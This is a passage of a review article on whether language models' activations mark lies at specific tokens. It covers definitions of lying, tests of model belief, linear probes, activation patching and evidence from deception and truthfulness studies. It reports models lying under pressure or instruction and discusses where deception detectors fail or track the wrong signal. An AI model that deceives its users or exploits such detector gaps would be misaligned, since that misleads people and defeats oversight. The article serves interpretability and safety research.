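# Do language models mark their own lies token by token? Evidence from probes and interventions

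## Lies, beliefs and how researchers read a model's activations

Large language models, the neural networks that continue text in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state things that contradict what they give as the truth elsewhere. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models of early 2025 under pressure to mislead somebody. The ten models whose rates it lists lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of the examples.

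It is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether a false answer is a lie, because an ignorant model and a lying one may produce the same words. Researchers therefore also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, and train small classifiers, called probes, to tell lying from honesty using them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a working detector would be useful both in safety testing and after release. Researchers don't yet know whether activations mark a lie at the words that state it, elsewhere in the response, or only across the response as a whole.

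### Falsehoods, mistakes, lies and deception

A person selling a used car knows the gearbox has a fault but, when a buyer asks, says "the gearbox is fine". That statement is false whatever the seller believes. If the seller's mechanic had missed the fault and the seller didn't know about it, the same statement would be an honest mistake rather than a lie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, in which a person lies by making a statement to someone else while believing it false and intending the other person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. If a seller tells a buyer "the gearbox is fine" while believing it is faulty, and intends the buyer to believe the statement, the seller has lied even if a garage repaired the gearbox overnight without telling them.

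Deception covers different ground. A seller who answers "I drove it to the coast and back on Sunday" may be telling the truth in order to leave the buyer with a false belief. Philosophers call this a palter. A seller who changes the subject deceives by omission, and on the traditional definition that is no lie either, since it involves no statement. (Some philosophers disagree and count any intentionally deceptive message as a lie.)

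| What the seller knows or thinks | What the seller says | Is the statement false? | Does the seller believe it false? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of the fault | "The gearbox is fine" | Yes | Yes | Lie |
| Has heard of no fault, though there is one | "The gearbox is fine" | Yes | No | Honest mistake |
| Thinks there is a fault, but a garage has repaired it | "The gearbox is fine" | No | Yes | Lie that happens to be true |
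| Knows of the fault | "I drove it to the coast and back on Sunday" | No | No | Deception without a lie |
| Knows of the fault | Changes the subject | No statement | No statement | Deception by omission |

Intention is the hardest part to establish in language models. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that much behaviour that looks like this could be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads its predator, but it does not reason about the predator's beliefs the way a bluffing poker player reasons about an opponent's. A model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the target seems to believe and see whether the model's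 behaviour changes in response.

Most experiments avoid this work by testing for something narrower. Ren and colleagues write an intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not check for it separately. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave out intent and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. From here on, "lie" means a knowing falsehood in this sense. A drawback of this definition is that a model writing dialogue for a dishonest car dealer in a novel might often count as lying. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether this kind of role-play is knowing falsehood at all.

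### Three tests of belief

All of this depends on what the model believes, which researchers can't look up directly. Checking its answers against the facts is no substitute, because that mostly measures knowledge. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computation spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two rankings match), whereas honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Using a probe to find the model's beliefs would be circular, because the probe must first be trained on labelled examples.

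The remaining evidence is about how the model behaves and how it came to be. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) defends the modest view that a belief is worth attributing to a model if it predicts what the model does. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept every such prediction and still deny that the model believes anything. This view seems sufficient for detecting lies, because it requires the model to have a stable answer that differs from its statement, without taking a position on whether the model has a mind.

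Hollinsworth and colleagues define a transcript as containing a knowing falsehood if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model, given the context C, believes is false. C is everything before that response, including any reasoning the model wrote out. They accept any one of three kinds of evidence as establishing a belief.

The simplest way to establish what a model believes is to find clear evidence in its context. For example, a model working as a sales agent opens an inspection report that lists a cracked gear, then tells the buyer that the gearbox is fine. Anyone who reads the whole transcript can label it, and the label holds for any competent model, so such examples are easy to collect. The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts. However, a model may not believe what its context says. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which a secret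 service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. The reply included stage directions about the agent's "ramrod straight" posture. It reads like fiction, and it is doubtful that the model believed there had been a breach.

A second kind of evidence is the answer the model gives once the pressure to lie is gone. The researcher makes the smallest change to the prompt that removes the incentive, and checks that the model now gives the other answer with high probability. The model's training must give us reason to expect that the incentive would produce the false statement, and the neutral prompt must not contain a competing incentive. For the sales agent, this could mean deleting a line about commission and asking about the gearbox again. Ren and colleagues ask three times without pressure, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the answers disagree.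 Hollinsworth and colleagues are stricter in one of their evaluations. They keep a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same letter in all ten runs, and then add a hint that favours a different letter.

This test assumes that the model believes the same thing under the neutral prompt and the pressured one, which it may not. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when the instruction was "pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that the plain instruction had changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. Questioning a model during a suspected lie may not reveal what it believes, because a lying model can keep lying when questioned.

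Belief can also come from training. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a fact if it predicts a body of text well and could only do so by having learned that fact. The training may be the developer's own or a later round by researchers. For example, one could fine-tune the sales agent on thousands of service records in which this car's gearbox fails, and leave the fault out of the prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning implanted beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge, though those that contradicted basic facts about the world stayed brittle. It is less clear what a model believes when it has been trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase. It might believe that its answer is false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

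Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the context alone proves what the model believes, and introspective otherwise. Probes they trained on contextual falsehoods also detected many introspective ones.

### Tokens and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "The gearbox is fine" might become five tokens: "The", "gear", "box", "is" and "fine". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. A program draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text.

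Inside, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. A 200-token answer from a 60-layer model has 12,000 activations, each of which may be thousands of numbers long. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, and in models that generate text it reads only from the current position and earlier ones. The activation at a token can therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it.

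This affects where a lie could show. The model computes the activation at "is" before the word "fine" exists, and uses it to calculate the probabilities of "fine", "faulty" and every other possible next word. That activation may well carry information about what is coming, but only as a forecast or a plan. The activation at "fine" comes after the word is in the text and helps determine the next one. The same tokens also give the same activations whoever wrote them, so a researcher can feed a model a lie someone else wrote and record activations as if the model had written it.

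### Probes and their scores

A probe is a classifier that predicts a label from activations. The usual sort is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

A logistic function then turns the score into a value between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability of a lie:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1.5. The score is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73. To find w and b, researchers collect activations from examples labelled "lie" or "honest", use an optimiser to find the values whose predictions best fit the labels, and test the probe on examples left out of the fitting. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along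 it.

The standard measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Say a probe gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, the lie scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.11 ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, so reversing the sign of its scores would raise its AUROC to 0.89.

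AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks answers, but using the probe to flag lies requires a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 catches two lies and wrongly flags one honest answer, while a cut-off of 0.65 catches the same two lies with no false alarms. The choice of cut-off matters more when lies are rare. Whatever its AUROC, a probe that flags 1% of honest answers will raise 100 false alarms for every 10,000 honest answers.

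### Information a model holds and information it uses

A successful probe shows that researchers can decode the label from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that some researchers took a good score as evidence of how a model does its task. First, the probe may have found something that merely accompanies lying. If the lies in its training set come from sales talk and the honest statements from encyclopedias, a detector of sales talk will do very well. Second, the activations may encode the information without later layers using it, as a model might encode a spelling mistake in the buyer's question without its answer depending on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend comparing a probe with one trained on random labels. That exposes a probe powerful enough to fit noise,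 but it would not expose the sales-talk detector. To learn what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens.

Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one token and layer with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that helps determine the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests which ones it needs. For the sales agent, one could copy activations from the run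 with the commission, where it says "fine", into the run without, where it says "faulty".

Steering changes the activations h to h + αv while the model writes, where v is a vector and α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the average activation on one set of examples from the average on another, but they can also use a probe's weights w. If adding v reliably makes a model lie more, the direction has some influence on lying, though it may be only one of several representations that do. A related test removes the component of h along w and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues caution that finding no change would not prove the information is unused, since the model may hold it in more than one place.

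A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "deception". The method can find features that nobody thought to look for, but a feature's name is a guess until someone changes the feature and sees the behaviour change with it.

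Suppose the model selling the car has read the inspection report and answers the buyer: "Thanks for asking. The gearbox is fine, and the car comes with two sets of keys." The car does come with two sets of keys, so only "the gearbox is fine" is false, but every token in the answer has an activation at every layer. Where in the answer, if anywhere, would a sign of the lie appear?

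## What a lie signal at a single token would be, and the rival views

At least five answers are possible, and they predict different things about the sales agent's reply. Here h_t is the activation at token t, at some fixed layer, and f is a probe that turns h_t into a score. C is again everything before the response. The word "fine" is the completing token of the lie, meaning the first point at which the text states something the model believes false. Real scores are noisy, so "high" below means high enough to separate the cases most of the time.

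### Five hypotheses

A lie signal at a single token would be a pattern whose score f(h_t) is high when token t completes a statement that the model itself asserts but believes is false, and low at every other token. In the example, the score would be high at "fine" and low at "asking" and "keys". It would also be low at "fine" if the model had never seen the inspection report and was honestly mistaken.

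A falsehood signal at the word has to meet fewer conditions. Its score f(h_t) is high when t completes any statement the model believes false, whoever asserts it and for whatever reason. If the buyer writes "I see the gearbox is fine", the score is high at the buyer's "fine" too. Smith and colleagues think a feature like this would be a useful input to a lie detector. The detector would still have to establish who was asserting the statement. Either signal might also have to be graded, because insincerity can come in degrees when a speaker is uncertain, as Marsili points out in *Lying and Insincerity*.

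If deception is a lasting state, f(h_t) is high on most of the response's tokens once the context has set the model to deceive. This includes the tokens in "Thanks for asking" and in the true remark about the keys.

The fourth hypothesis concerns timing. Let p_t be the chance that the finished response deceives, given the context and the first t tokens x_1 to x_t, if the model writes the rest freely:

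p_t = P(finished response deceives | C, x_1, …, x_t)

A commitment point is a token where p_t rises sharply, and the hypothesis is that it comes before the lie. If the agent had opened with "Good news!", p_t might have jumped from 0.3 to 0.9 there, several words before "fine". *The Point of No Return* (2026) calls these jumps commitment junctures and estimates such chances by sampling continuations of a model's reasoning. A probe could help find these jumps only if h_t near the jump carries information about how the response will turn out.

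If deception is a whole-response property, no function f of a single activation h_t separates deceptive responses from honest ones, but some function g(h_1, …, h_T) of all T activations does. Suppose two tokens each carry a value of +1 or −1 at random, and the response is deceptive exactly when the values differ. Each token is +1 half the time whether or not the response is deceptive, so a probe on either token alone does no better than chance. The product of the two values, however, is −1 for every deceptive response and +1 for every honest one. A single threshold on their average would not separate the two groups, because the average is 0 for deceptive responses and either +1 or −1 for honest ones. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes uses the covariance of activations across tokens, which could detect this kind of pattern.

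Several of these views can be true together, because they are mostly claims about which patterns exist. A model could commit to lying at "Good news!", stay in a deceptive state for the rest of the response and still mark the false word. It could also have a lie signal and a falsehood signal along different directions. The views compete as explanations of what a particular probe detects. The whole-response hypothesis, however, rules out both a lie signal at the word and a lasting deceptive state for the deception it covers, because either would let a single-token probe succeed. It is compatible with a falsehood signal, because a model might mark false statements word by word without any single token showing whether the response misleads somebody.

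### Hard cases

The table gives what each hypothesis predicts for six awkward cases.

| Case | Lie signal at the word | Falsehood signal at the word | Lasting deceptive state | Commitment point | Whole-response property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: asked about faults, the agent mentions only the keys | None | None | High throughout | Before the end of the response | Present |
| Misleading truth: "I drove it to the coast and back on Sunday" | None | None | High throughout | Before the sentence is complete | Present |
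| Quoted falsehood: "The last owner claimed the gearbox was fine. He was wrong." | None | At "fine" | None | None | Absent |
| Confession: "I lied when I said the gearbox was fine" | None | Perhaps at "fine" | None, unless the state outlasts the lie | None here, perhaps one in the earlier response | Absent |
| Actor's line: a dealer in a novel says "The gearbox is fine" | Only if writing the line counts as asserting it | At "fine", if the gearbox is faulty in the story | Unclear | None, if no reader is misled | Absent, if no reader is misled |
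| A lie: "The human heart has two chambers" | At "chambers" or later | At "chambers" or later | High throughout | At "two" or earlier | Present |

No single token completes an omission. The agent could still mention the gearbox at any point until the response ends, so the omission is certain only then. A high score earlier would have to reflect a plan to leave the fault out, or a general state.

There is some evidence on misleading truths. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) trained probes on about 6,200 true and false statements and tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and a misleading answer that isn't false. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading answer was a remark about the prey of African predators. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 83.5% of the lies, 53.6% of the misleading answers and 22.7%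 of the honest ones. A falsehood signal explains why the probe flagged lies most often, but not why it flagged misleading answers more than twice as often as honest ones.

In this version of the test, the model was given the answers without the questions. A remark about predators is true and not misleading when nobody has asked about hippos, so the extra flags probably come from something other than deceptiveness in these sentences, all of which Berger wrote by hand. When both training and testing included the questions, the rates were 83.5%, 74.2% and 7.2%. That looks more like sensitivity to misleading answers, though a probe that had learned to detect answers that don't address the question would produce similar rates.

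Quotation is the cleanest way to separate a lie signal from a falsehood signal, provided the quotation is not meant to mislead. If the agent tells the buyer only that "the last owner said the gearbox is fine", it is using a true report to mislead.

Confessions raise a further problem, because a probe may respond to the subject of the text. "I lied when I said the gearbox was fine" is an honest statement about deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) found that their probe fired far less on responses to ordinary requests unrelated to deception, which they took as a sign that it may partly detect text about deception rather than deceptive text.

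The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an actor's line as a statement but not normally as a lie, because the actor doesn't intend the audience to believe it. It becomes a lie if the actor uses a line about dying to convince the audience that he really is ill. When a model plays a character, it is also unclear whether the character's beliefs count or the assistant's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models play 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its usual assistant self. One existing probe, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", reached an AUROC of 0.901 on Llama 3.3 70B when the false answers were given under the character's instructions and the true ones under the assistant's. When both were given under the character's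 instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.328, meaning the probe usually scored true answers as more likely to be lies than false ones. The probe may have been following the character's beliefs, or it may equally have been tracking disobedience, since a model told to play a flat-earther disobeys when it says the Earth is round.

In the heart example, a model that believes the heart has four chambers writes "The human heart has two chambers". At "two" the sentence is not yet false, because it could continue with "atria" and be true. If the context is the same, h_t at "two" is identical in the true and false sentences, so no probe can tell them apart at that token. Even "chambers" doesn't quite settle it, since the model could go on to write "on each side". A high probe score at "two" may reflect a plan to write "chambers", or only how improbable the model found "two". Anyone who trains a probe on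 word-by-word labels has to decide which word to call false, and that decision affects what the probe learns.

### The case for localization

The argument for a signal at the word is that particular words carry a lie's content. To lie, a model must select words that conflict with what it represents as true, so the activations where it selects them should carry some trace of that conflict.

One objection to the first premise is that plenty of deception has no false content. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own detectors in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. The detectors score only assertions, but a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. The natural reply is to restrict the claim to lies. That saves the premise, but even a perfect lie signal would still miss deception that involves no false statements.

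The second premise is harder to defend. "The gearbox is fine" becomes true if one changes "fine" to "faulty" or, assuming the radio works, "gearbox" to "radio". Which word is false therefore depends on the true sentence used for comparison. The problem is worse for short answers. In one family of FIBS transcripts, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No", so everything that makes "Yes" a lie is in the earlier text. A defender can reply that the token completing a statement needs no comparison sentence, because it is where the statement becomes definite, and that attention can bring the rest of the content there. This reply mostly works, but it changes the claim, because the signal at "fine" is then about the whole statement that ends there.

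There are two objections to the third premise. The first is that lying may involve no conflict at all. The model trained to give Alice wrong answers might do so without representing the right one at that moment. If there were a conflict, one might expect the model's predictions to be less certain. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured the average probability that models gave to the tokens they wrote, and how spread out their predictions were. Under some instructions to state falsehoods, these measures changed, but in different directions for different models. The defender can answer that a conflict inside the model needn't make its predictions less certain. A model might represent "faulty" in its activations while being almost certain to write "fine". But the premise would still need evidence from the activations themselves.

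The second objection is that the model may choose to lie before it starts writing the lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) examined the filler tokens between a question and the model's answer. At around layers 10 to 12, information about the question's subject and the instruction to lie moved into these tokens, and at around layer 13 the result moved to the last token before the answer. Switching off parts of the network at the filler tokens often made the model tell the truth again. At least when the model was instructed to lie, much of the computation that produced the lie therefore happened before its first word.

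A defender could reply that even if a model settled on lying much earlier, it must still give "fine" a higher probability than "faulty" at that point in the sentence. But the model computes those probabilities from the activation at "is", the token before. A probe at "fine" itself might show that the model represents the statement as false, which is closer to a falsehood signal than to the point where the model chooses to lie.

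### The case for a whole-response property

The opposing argument starts from the premise that whether any response deceives depends on the speaker's aim, the listener's existing beliefs and what the response leaves out. The encyclopedia entry retells a joke in which Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is travelling to Pinsk, and Trofim accuses him of saying so only to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk. If Trofim is right about the motive, Pavel's true answer is an attempt to deceive, but only because Pavel expects Trofim to disbelieve it. Inspecting the word "Pinsk" would not reveal the attempt unless it also revealed that expectation.

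For each of the three dependencies, one could object that a single activation could contain the relevant information anyway. For the aim, the objection is that a model trying to mislead someone may represent that aim at every token, which would be a lasting deceptive state. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that probes trained on pairs of instructions capture deceptive intent rather than content-specific patterns. The reply is that when a prompt tells a model to deceive, the intent is already in the text. An aim the model arrived at by itself might be represented differently, or might not have a compact representation.

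The relevant fact about the listener is the model's picture of them, which is also inside the model. Berger suggests looking for second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. Even if researchers found them, a detector would have to combine at least two things: what the model takes to be true and what it expects the listener to conclude. These might not both be readable at the same token.

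The decision to leave out the gearbox may be visible at some early token. By the last token, the model could in principle have recorded that the response never mentioned the gearbox, but it doesn't need such a record to leave something out.

The argument shows that the label "deceptive" depends on the whole response and its setting. It does not show that the activations spread the information out in the same way, which is an empirical question. The argument is even weaker for lies, because one knowing falsehood is enough to make a response count as a lie. A detector that could score each statement correctly could therefore classify the whole response by its highest score.

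How much this matters for safety depends on whether a lie detector would be enough. Smith and colleagues suggest that detecting known falsehoods could also catch strategic deception, though it would miss more. Berger disputes this, citing the American court case *Bronston v. United States*. A lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months, which was true but hid the fact that he had had personal accounts too. However, Smith and colleagues also imagine asking a model follow-up questions and applying the detector to its answers. If asked "Did you personally have an account?", Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or visibly refuse to answer. This seems a good reply when someone knows to ask, but it helps less with an omission that nobody suspects.

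### What attention does to the evidence

An attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's activation. If a head at "keys" gives "fine" a weight of 0.2, the information it copies from "fine" is multiplied by 0.2 and added to the activation at "keys". A probe that succeeds at "keys" may therefore be detecting information about "fine".

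Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on the marker that ends the assistant's turn. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.976, even when both kinds followed the same character's instructions. The marker is the same token in every response and has almost no meaning of its own, so the information must have come from earlier tokens. A single activation can therefore be enough to classify a short answer, which counts against the whole-response hypothesis for lies of this sort. But the result doesn't show where the information first arose, so we can't say the probe found a lie at the marker.

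Copying can also make a lie signal at a single word look like a lasting state. If the model marks "fine" and attention then carries the mark forward, every later token may score high, including the true words about the keys. The tokens before the lie are more informative, because attention cannot copy the mark back to them. A lasting state should already produce high scores at "Thanks for asking".

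High scores before the lie still wouldn't prove that the model was in a deceptive state, because they could be traces of the instruction. As a control, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) instructed models to lie or to be honest, then inserted responses that stated no value, so there was nothing to lie about. Probes that averaged over the tokens of these responses still distinguished the two instructions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the individual tokens of a matched pair that differs only in whether the model has a deceptive persona, so any difference in score at the same word must come from the context. Both designs detect something that persists across tokens, but neither shows whether it is a readiness to deceive or a lingering trace of the prompt.

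### What must hold inside a model for a detector to work

A signal at "fine" in one conversation is useful only if something like it appears in other lies. Smith and colleagues make this the central condition, arguing that a detector can work beyond the examples used to build it only if a consistent mechanism is at work whenever a model lies or deceives. They note that the same applies to methods that don't look inside the model. For example, interrogating people works, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be under more stress, even though someone can lie without it.

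In November 2025 they thought such a mechanism mostly did exist for strategic deception, but in the text, because models struggled to carry out complicated deceptive plans without writing out their reasoning, which people could then read. The easiest case for a detector that uses activations would be a deception feature that has to be active whenever the model deceives, whether it helps cause the deception or is a by-product of it.

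For the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception, they instead expect by default that each situation has its own mechanism. There would then be many lie signals, none of them general. For example, the model that gives Alice wrong answers might have a good signal at the false word that a probe trained on sales talk would never detect.

The results of Hopkins and colleagues fit the expectation of bespoke mechanisms. They fine-tuned models to judge whether their own answers were lies, which raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training set but gave only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Transfer followed surface resemblance. For example, training on one kind of denied ability helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. These results aren't direct evidence about mechanisms, because the detectors answered a question in words.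 Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that some of the labels may be wrong, or that models may have no access to the causes of their own answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained on 28 families of examples and read activations directly, found transfer to quite different lies. The expectation of bespoke mechanisms therefore seems plausible for narrow trained reflexes but much less certain for lies in general.

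Smith and colleagues also consider cases in which a model has no internal signal of deception to find. One example is a model that is only an enormous table of stored replies. Some of its replies might count as strategic deception, judging by its behaviour, but no pattern in the table would mark them. Nobody thinks language models work like this. A more realistic comparison is a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents discovered attacks. The pattern is real and an opponent can exploit it, even though the search produces each instance separately.

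This view rests on a more general argument about levels of description. "The agent is trying to mislead the buyer" describes intentions, while "this direction is active at layer 30" describes how a network computes, and progress on the second kind of description doesn't automatically yield the first. Sometimes the two correspond closely. Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers refusal, so one can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement. Deception may instead break down into simpler parts, such as a picture of the world, a picture of the user and a goal, each with its own representation. The same belief might also have several overlapping representations, depending on how a question is phrased. Or deception might consist in how a model's parts work together, in which case looking for a separate deception feature would repeat the mistake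 of the visitor in Gilbert Ryle's example, who has seen the colleges and libraries and asks where the university is.

The argument isn't evidence that deception actually works this way, and the refusal direction shows that a simple match can occur. But it does mean that a model could be deceiving someone even if we find no deception feature. In a model that deceived the way the chess program plays discovered attacks, a probe might find no general sign of deception at any token or across the response. The model could still have commitment points, because p_t depends only on what the model goes on to write.

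## Signals at the words that make a statement false

Most evidence for a signal at particular words comes from research on false statements, whether or not they were lies. Researchers first looked for the tokens at which a model represents a statement's truth, and later trained probes to score every token of a response.

### Where patching located truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Their prompt contained two statements about cities, already marked TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to mark: "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Changing "Chicago" to "Toronto" makes that statement true. They patched activations from the Toronto version into the Chicago version, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the model now favoured "TRUE":

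effect = log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the replacements mattered at three places: at the city's name, at "Canada" and the full stop after it, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to give its verdict. At the city's name, the replacement just swaps in another city. But "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both versions, so their activations can differ only because attention has brought in information about the city. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that these two tokens store whether the statement is true.

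This supports the idea that information about a statement's truth appears at the token that completes it. The two versions differed at "Chicago", but the information accumulated where the statement became definite. The location varied with the topic in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the information accumulated at the end of the sentence for statements about cities but not for statements about what Spanish words mean.

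The prompt asked for a verdict, which may have given the model a reason to work out the truth. When Marks and Tegmark removed the examples and the question, true and false statements still separated clearly in the activations at the full stop.

A more serious worry is that false statements are often improbable text, so a probe for falsehood might only be measuring improbability. Negation helps separate the two. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country as the next word. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability correlated at −0.63. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the truth probes must have been using something besides probability.

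Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activations at the end of the statement along a candidate truth direction, to see whether the model would change its verdict. They derived the direction from statements about cities and their negations, and tested it on statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model marks false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it marks true ones. On the 13B model, the shift from false to true scored 0.85 and the shift from true to false scored 0.97. These are large effects, but a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability were closely correlated in the Spanish statements, which may explain part of this.

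Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from their experiments, in which the models read statements that the researchers had written. If a prompt asks for an incorrect answer and the text then says that Paris is in Egypt, they class that as compliance.

### Exact answer tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that models had written themselves. Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from ten datasets, and the researchers labelled each answer right or wrong. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might name Hartford and then describe the city at length, but only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The researchers call such words the exact answer tokens, meaning the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring any text that follows. In practice, they used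 a language model to identify these tokens.

They then trained a separate probe for each position in the response. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions, on sentences that test for gender bias (Winobias) and on mathematics.

| Where the probe reads | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, Winobias | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, Winobias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
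|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The exact answer token gave the best result every time, though on trivia with Llama the margin was only 0.02. When an answer had several tokens, the last worked better than the first, and the token just after the answer worked about as well as the last. This roughly fits the idea that an answer becomes right or wrong only once it is complete.

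The model hasn't written anything by the end of the question, so the score there needs a different explanation. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the activation at that point reflects whether the model can answer the question. Some of the signal at the answer may have the same source. A model that lies about a gearbox it has read about can answer the question, so that part of the signal wouldn't help detect the lie.

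These results also don't meet the earlier definition of a falsehood signal at the word. Each position had its own probe, so the peak shows where correctness is easiest to read. Nobody ran a single probe over the whole response to check whether its score stayed low at the other words. When tested on a new dataset, the probes rarely did better than a simple score based on the model's output probabilities, unless the two datasets called for similar skills, such as recalling facts.

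Orgad and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing for lies. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be correct. For some kinds of question on which the model showed no preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. A lie involves a similar mismatch, but these models had no reason to mislead anybody. Ranking the right answer highest with a probe is also weaker evidence that a model believes it than if the model consistently gave that answer when asked.

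What does a probe at the answer actually read? Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested this on 12 models by blocking attention from the key words of the question to everything after them. For some answers the probe's verdict flipped. For others it hardly moved, and it stayed about the same even when the researchers removed the question and gave the model its answer alone. The signal can therefore come from the relation between the question and the answer, or from the answer by itself. Verdicts that depended on the question were more common for well-known subjects and for questions the model tended to get right. Verdicts that depended only on the answer were more common for obscure subjects. (Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by whether the verdict flipped, so some of the contrast is built in, but replacing the subject of the question with a different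 one gave the same pattern.)

Luo and colleagues studied only mistakes, but this distinction seems important for lies too. A liar normally knows the answer, so if lies leave a mark at the word, it would more likely resemble the signal that depends on the question. The signal in the answer alone may reflect guessing, and a model that has read about the cracked gear isn't guessing.

### A probe trained on word-by-word labels

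A lie detector would be more useful if it could highlight the false word in a response. In April 2025, a researcher posted a short experiment that attempted this. Existing deception probes tended to give scores that fluctuated within a response or stayed high nearly everywhere. The researcher wanted scores precise enough that a monitoring model could ask follow-up questions about the suspicious passage.

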